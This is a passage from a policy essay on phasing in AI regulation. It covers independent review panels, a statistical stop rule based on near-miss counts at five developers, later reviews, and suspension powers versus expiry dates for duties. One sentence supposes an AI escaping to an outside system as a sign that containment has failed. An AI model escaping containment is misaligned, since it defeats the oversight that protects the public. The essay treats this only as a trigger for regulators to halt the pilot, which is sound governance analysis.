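The panel should see the unredacted evidence, and most of its members should work for neither the regulator nor the industry. It has to report before anyone commits to a date for expansion. The NRC's commissioners set their expansion date less than three weeks into the pilot.

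A stop rule can be too sensitive or too lax. The five developers would normally have about 25 near misses in a quarter. If these are independent, chance alone would reach a threshold of 38 in fewer than one quarter in a hundred, while a doubled rate would reach it about 97 percent of the time. Clustered near misses would cause more false alarms. A single escape to an outside system should trigger a stop whatever the count, because it shows that containment has failed. The regulator also has to warn developers outside the pilot, because several developers may share a supplier.

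After full coverage, the regulator should hold its review on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the last developer enters, and look for effects the pilot could not show. It might find that evaluators have left pre-release testing to fill the new posts, or that companies have moved risky work just below the threshold. Illinois will have such a review by January 2029, but its agency can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

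A review is much more useful if the regulator can act on it. The SEC could restore a restriction on short sales without asking Congress, and it still took years. A legislature could let the regulator suspend a specified duty for up to six months and require it to explain publicly why, while keeping permanent repeal for itself. The legislature could also make the requirement expire after three years unless it votes for renewal. An expiry date forces a decision, but a useful rule may lapse because legislators are busy or developers lobby hard. A temporary power to suspend is safer for duties that protect the public, such as incident reporting. An expiry date makes more sense for a duty that is dangerous in itself, such as running the most capable models without safeguards, because those who want to continue it should have to make the case.
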